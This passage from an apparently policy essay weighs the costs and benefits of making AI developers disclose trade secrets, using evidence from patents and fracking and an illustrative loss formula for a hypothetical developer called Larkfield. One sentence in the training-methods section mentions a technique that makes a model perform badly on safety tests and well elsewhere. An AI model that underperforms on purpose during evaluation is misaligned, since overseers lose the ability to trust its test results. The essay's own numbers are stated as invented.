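The patent results apply only partly to AI, because inventors who published could still get a patent. They could also claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and the grant. Publication could help an inventor find licensees too. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical licensing deals came about ten months sooner after the change. A developer forced to publish a trade secret gets no exclusive rights in return and has nothing left to license. The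 finding about duplicate research applies better to AI. If Larkfield published the result of its virology experiment, competitors could skip that experiment whether or not Larkfield owned a patent.

The quality of a disclosure matters as well as its timing. Patent examiners differ in how strictly they require applicants to describe an invention adequately, and applicants can't choose their examiner. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* that patents from lenient examiners had poorer descriptions and led to less follow-on innovation. This suggests that a vague summary of an AI training method would help competitors little, which limits both the harm and the benefit of publishing it.

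### How quickly competitors would copy

Pennsylvania's fracking law allows an unusually direct test of whether companies copy what the state makes public. For more than a year, drillers had to give the regulator their chemical recipes, but competitors could hardly get them. Later, the state made new recipes easy to find online. In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) obtained the earlier recipes partly through public-records requests and compared 4,862 wells from both periods.

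Different companies' recipes became more similar once the earlier recipe was public. Wells also produced more gas if their recipes resembled the recent, public recipes of the most productive companies. Resembling recipes that were still hidden made no detectable difference, so the companies were probably copying rather than finding the same ideas independently. For an otherwise average well drilled by one company, Hunt, moving from low to high similarity raised predicted output by 29 percent, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet of gas per foot of fracture over six months.

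The leaders then experimented less. At the most productive quarter of companies, the share of wells using experimental chemical combinations fell from 15 percent before disclosure to 5.7 percent afterwards, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier draft. Part of this fall might have happened anyway as the industry settled on methods that worked. Fetter and colleagues don't try to calculate whether society gained or lost overall, since faster copying helps the industry now and fewer experiments may hurt it later.

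This is a serious reason not to make AI developers publish their training recipes. Competing gas companies in Pennsylvania could see both what went into a well and how much gas came out, so they knew whose recipe to copy. AI developers' competitors can already judge a model's performance from public tests and by using the product, and a published recipe would also show them how it was trained. A statement that Larkfield's model crossed its danger threshold is different because it describes a result of the training without revealing the recipe.

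Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, measured salts associated with fracking in rivers and streams and found that the same kind of disclosure law also reduced fracking's effect on the water by 9 to 14 percent. Companies didn't drill significantly less, but they adopted better practices, including fewer wastewater spills. The paper attributes the improvement to public pressure. The gains were greatest where local media and activists were strongest.

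AI disclosures would need a similar audience. People who live near a well know it could affect them and can have their water tested, but the possible victims of a biological attack don't know who they are, so the pressure on Larkfield would have to come from customers, journalists, insurers and officials. Neither fracking study tests how much of the environmental benefit required full recipes. A list of chemicals without the amounts, as Colorado now requires, might have produced much of the same pressure while giving competitors less to copy.

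### Distillation

Developers also fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their model's outputs. The threat is real, but narrower secrecy rules would usually add little to it. As Musser explains, distillation requires only observing a model's inputs and outputs, which any paying customer can do. Larkfield could publish its test results without giving a copier any more outputs to train on.

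The risk would grow if a law required developers to publish large samples of a model's raw reasoning, because a competitor could train its own model on that text to reason in the same way. Legislators who want to know whether a model's reasoning is honest could ask for a measurement instead, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 Thinking, or let approved reviewers read the raw text in confidence.

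Distillation also affects what a secret is worth, because if competitors can already copy much of a model's behaviour soon after its release, the developer's lead will be short whether or not it has to publish anything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, and cites an estimate of four months from Epoch AI. These figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to the catching up, or how far a developer leads its nearest competitor with a closed model, which could be a shorter gap.

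### Attackers and foreign governments

Criminals and foreign intelligence services can also read public documents, and how much they gain depends on the information. Weights would let them run the model without the developer's monitoring, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help them get around it. A list of the websites a developer scrapes could help someone decide where to plant corrupted data, although the European Union already requires developers to publish the main ones.

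Some attacks don't require the developer to disclose anything. Musser describes "membership inference", in which an outsider works out from a model's answers whether particular data was in its training set. A developer that cites this risk as a reason for withholding a list of datasets should explain what the list would add to the risk.

Security can also be a weaker objection to disclosure than it sounds. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in their index disclosed how they protect their model against theft. They believe companies can give enough detail to earn the index's point for this disclosure with "minimal, if any, loss to security". Anthropic and Google both earned it, though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues' judgement applies to fairly general descriptions and wouldn't justify publishing the layout of a company's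 network.

Foreign states are a special problem for rules that expose training methods, because a method disclosed to the public is also available to state-backed developers abroad. Such a developer may already have the chips and engineers that a startup lacks, so it could make better use of the method.

### The burden on small companies

A company has to collect information, check it and pay lawyers before it can publish a legally required report. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that these costs fall hardest on startups, which may not employ a lawyer. Penalties for mistakes make the checking more expensive, and differing state laws add to the work. Over time, Perault expects such mandates to leave large companies with more of the market. His firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in the outcome, and he gives no cost figures,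 but the mechanism is plausible. One company told the index team that its staff were too busy to prepare a report.

The objection is much weaker against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Removing a right to redact might save some work, because companies would no longer have to justify their redactions. Small companies have also disclosed a lot voluntarily. Writer and AI21 Labs, both startups, scored 72 and 66 on the index, while Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. These scores don't measure what it would cost the startups to publish the same information under threat of a fine.

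Perault proposes a short fact sheet for each base model, listing items such as its release date, supported languages and scores on standard tests. Startups that adapt someone else's model wouldn't have to describe how the original developer trained it, which is a sensible exemption for any disclosure law. But the fact sheet wouldn't include the result of Larkfield's biological-weapon trial, so it would save small companies money partly by leaving out the information that matters most for safety.

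### Would companies write less down?

If employees expect outsiders to read their safety assessments, they may describe problems by phone or leave them out of the file. Regulators could then never obtain a record of these problems, and the company's own managers might learn less too.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have a good reason to keep thorough records anyway. A company that harms someone may have to show that it took reasonable care, and records help it do so. The paper cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good documentation of a company's governance can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. It also argues that strict documentation standards for aviation software helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

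Their argument is strongest for careful companies. A company that knows its tests were inadequate may prefer to have no record of them. Aviation companies keep detailed files because regulators require them. Lawsuits already give AI developers a reason to write less, yet the internal documents in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were frank enough that Anthropic and Meta wanted to hide parts of them. The employees who wrote them may not have expected a judge to read them, so the cases aren't evidence of how people write when they expect publication.

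A law can reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test, as an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act did. It could then require them to publish only the conclusion, so Larkfield's staff could discuss their doubts in writing without expecting the discussion to be published.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough formula can show which of these costs matter most. It estimates the profit a developer would lose because disclosure let competitors catch up sooner:

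Loss = p × s × R × (T0 − T1)

Here *p* is the chance that competitors don't already have the secret, and *s* is the share of the developer's lead that the secret explains. *R* is the yearly profit from being ahead. *T0* is the number of years the lead would last without disclosure, and *T1* is the number with disclosure.

Suppose a law made Larkfield publish a method for filtering training data. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 50 percent chance that competitors lack the method, and the method accounts for a tenth of Larkfield's lead. The lead is worth $100 million a year, and disclosure would shorten the method's part of it from one year to three months. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million × 0.75, or $3.75 million.

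Suppose publishing the method might help outsiders prevent an accident that would cause $1 billion in damage, the amount at which SB 53 treats property damage as catastrophic. Disclosure would offset Larkfield's loss if it reduced the accident's probability by 0.375 percentage points, because 0.375 percent of $1 billion is $3.75 million.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

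| Change | Loss | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.75 million | 0.375 points |
| Competitors certainly lack the secret (p = 1) | $7.5 million | 0.75 points |
| The lead lasts 4.4 months without disclosure | $0.58 million | 0.058 points |
| The lead is worth $5 billion a year | $187.5 million | 18.75 points |
| The secret explains the whole lead (s = 1) | $37.5 million | 3.75 points |
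| The secret explains a thousandth of the lead (s = 0.001) | $37,500 | 0.00375 points |

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the loss, so each one's importance depends on how widely it can vary. The chance that competitors lack a secret can't exceed 1. The value of a lead varies enormously between companies, and for the most successful developer it could make even a useful training method too expensive to publish. But for a given company, that value is the same whichever passage the law exposes. The share of the lead that a secret explains can range from almost nothing to all of it, and legislators control this input by choosing which information to cover.

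The formula overstates the cost to society by counting all of Larkfield's lost profit, although competitors and customers would gain some of that money. But it also leaves out real costs, including research that companies would no longer do, help to attackers, compliance, and any loss of voluntary cooperation with government testers. It ignores compensation that a court might order the state to pay. It deliberately excludes sales that Larkfield loses because customers learn about a danger, since protecting a company from informed customers isn't a purpose of trade-secret law.

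The benefit is even harder to estimate than the loss. If disclosure reduced the risk of an accident by a tenth, a figure borrowed from the fracking result, publishing the filtering method would be worthwhile only if the accident had at least a 3.75 percent chance of happening without disclosure. But the fracking result concerns routine pollution, which is very different from a rare catastrophe, and nobody has shown that publishing AI test results reduces the risk of large or small accidents by that much.

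### Weights, training methods, test methods and test results

The formula gives very different results for different kinds of information. The inputs are again invented. Publishing the weights would end Larkfield's lead at once, while publishing any other kind of information would shorten it from a year to three months. The last column is based on an assumed value of $5 billion a year for the lead.

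| Information | p | s | Loss at $100 million a year | Loss at $5 billion a year | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | $100 million | $5 billion | Impossible |
| Training method | 0.5 | 0.1 | $3.75 million | $187.5 million | 18.75 points |
| Test method | 0.5 | 0.01 | $375,000 | $18.75 million | 1.875 points |
| Test result | 0.5 | 0.001 | $37,500 | $1.875 million | 0.1875 points |

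For a developer whose lead is worth $5 billion, publishing the weights would cost more than the accident, and it could make an accident more likely because users could remove the safeguards. A law requiring every developer to publish its weights would be very hard to justify on these numbers, though companies that choose to do so may have good commercial reasons.

Training methods are the hardest case. Disclosing some of them would help outsiders find serious problems, such as a technique that makes a model perform badly on a safety test and well everywhere else. But training methods are also what competitors most want to copy, and the fracking evidence suggests that publishing them would discourage the best companies from experimenting. Letting officials or approved researchers examine them in confidence would keep much of the safety benefit and prevent most of the copying.

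A developer loses less by disclosing a test method, because copying it improves a competitor's tests but not its model. Disclosure can also be good for the public. If every developer used Larkfield's grading program, more of them might notice that their models could help a novice make a weapon. But Larkfield would lose some of the return on eight months' work and might not build the next program. If the law let Larkfield keep the program secret, the company could license it to competitors instead.

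Disclosing a bare test result would cost little even if the estimate in the table were ten times too low. The loss would then be $18.75 million, which equals the expected benefit of reducing the probability of a $1 billion accident by about 1.9 percentage points. Disclosing exact scores might cost a little more than stating that the model crossed its threshold, particularly before release.
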